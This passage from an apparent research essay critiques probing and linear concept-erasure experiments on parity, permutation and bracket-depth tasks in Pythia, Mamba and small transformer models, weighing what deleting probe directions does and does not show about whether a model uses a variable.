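On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had barely reduced performance, but deleting the larger subspace removed nearly all of it. Jiang found the same contrast in two pretrained models after training them further on parity. Deleting the larger subspace lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while deleting random subspaces of the same size (256 dimensions) lowered it by less than 0.03. The erasure was often incomplete, since new probes still scored 54% and 64% on average.

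For parity and permutations, the reversal is less informative than it appears. In the transformers, Jiang deleted the subspace after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output layer remain. The output layer is itself a linear classifier for the same label, so if no linear probe can read parity there, the output layer will probably fail too, whatever the earlier layers did. The same objection largely applies to the two pretrained models, where the deletions came in the last few layers. The depth result is more informative because that deletion came after the first of four layers. The result is clearest at 32 directions, because deleting a random subspace of 100 directions is already destructive.

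Jiang also deleted far more than necessary. According to *LEACE*, deleting at most K − 1 directions is enough to stop every linear probe from reading a variable with K classes, which means one direction for parity and five for the permutations. The random subspaces show that the number of deleted dimensions alone doesn't explain the losses, but iterative nullspace projection may also have removed other features that the model needed. Repeating the experiment by deleting only the differences between class means would be a cleaner test.

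One Mamba model trained on parity was an exception. It still solved the task after Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, although a new probe scored 51.4%. The final normalisation may explain this. It rescales each vector according to its size, so it can turn a difference in length that no linear probe could read into one that the output layer can use. Either way, parity must have survived in a nonlinear form. Jiang leaves removing nonlinear codes as an open problem and cites earlier work in which protection against one nonlinear classifier failed against another.

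Deleting a probe's direction can also have no effect because the activations barely vary along it. Jiang's probes read standardised activations, and converting their weights back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba, the probe's direction for parity carried no more variance than a random direction. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity. The ordinary regression probes for Mess3 beliefs had the same defect.

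### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

To see where a deletion does most damage, Jiang trained three pretrained models to output bracket depth and deleted the probe's direction from one layer at a time. The losses are again shares of the accuracy above chance:

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 19% | 8 | 30% |
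| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 4% | 10 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 1% | 20 | 46% |

In each model, the deletion did the most damage several layers before the probe reached its best score. Elazar and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT when they masked the word it had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions most around the third layer and in the last layer, although probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network.

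The direction of the gap makes sense if later layers have already used the variable, or if they encode it in so many directions that deleting one makes little difference. But the exact layers in Jiang's table are uncertain. Pythia-160M's probes were close to perfect from the seventh layer on, so its "most readable" layer was only slightly better than others in that range. The losses at the most damaging layers also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points. For parity, Pythia-160M's last layer was both the most readable and the most damaging. Since each deletion removes only one direction, by Jiang's argument the losses measure how fragile the code is at each layer rather than how much the model needs the variable.

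### How far the objection reaches the bracket study

Sharma and colleagues did not refit their probes, so they can't rule out that depth remained readable after the deletion. Their zero loss is therefore weak evidence by itself. The masking and patching results don't depend on deleting a probe's direction, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

However, Jiang's large losses for depth don't carry over to the bracket study. Jiang trained the models to output depth, so the last layer has to provide it. In the bracket study, depth is a by-product of predicting the next token, and the output layer can predict the right closing bracket without it. The rules of the task support the conclusion about the output layer better than the deletion does.

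A variable that a network needs for one training target can be almost unreadable in a network trained on another. In another of Jiang's experiments, one group of transformers learned to output the type of the current open bracket, and a second group learned to output depth on the same strings. Jiang then probed both groups for the type, using test cases in which it could not be predicted from the counts of earlier tokens. After the third layer, the probe scored 96% in the first group and 54% in the second, against a chance level of 50%.

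A related task gave the opposite result from the bracket study. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on strings that mix several independent kinds of bracket, whose pairs may cross. The models had to list every token that could come next. With six kinds of bracket, deleting one direction of a depth probe from the final stream reduced the share of fully correct strings to nearly zero, while deleting random directions had no effect.

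The difference between the tasks can explain this. In Singh's strings, a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its kind is above zero, so the output layer needs some information about depth. The score also exaggerates the damage. If errors were independent, a model right at 90% of positions would get only 7% of 25-token strings completely right.

Singh takes the collapse as a sign that the network has no other encoding of depth. That doesn't follow, because the output layer's weights are fixed and it couldn't have switched to another encoding even if one existed. In the example h = (y, y), an output layer that reads only the first coordinate would fail in the same way. A refitted probe would show whether depth was still readable.

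Neither bracket study tests whether attention needs depth to find the right bracket. Testing this would require removing depth from the residual stream before the second-layer attention, using the class means for each depth, and checking with a new probe that the removal worked. If the head still found the current open bracket, it wouldn't need a linear code for depth. If it no longer found the bracket, researchers would have to compare the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size, and check that the head could still distinguish bracket types and positions.
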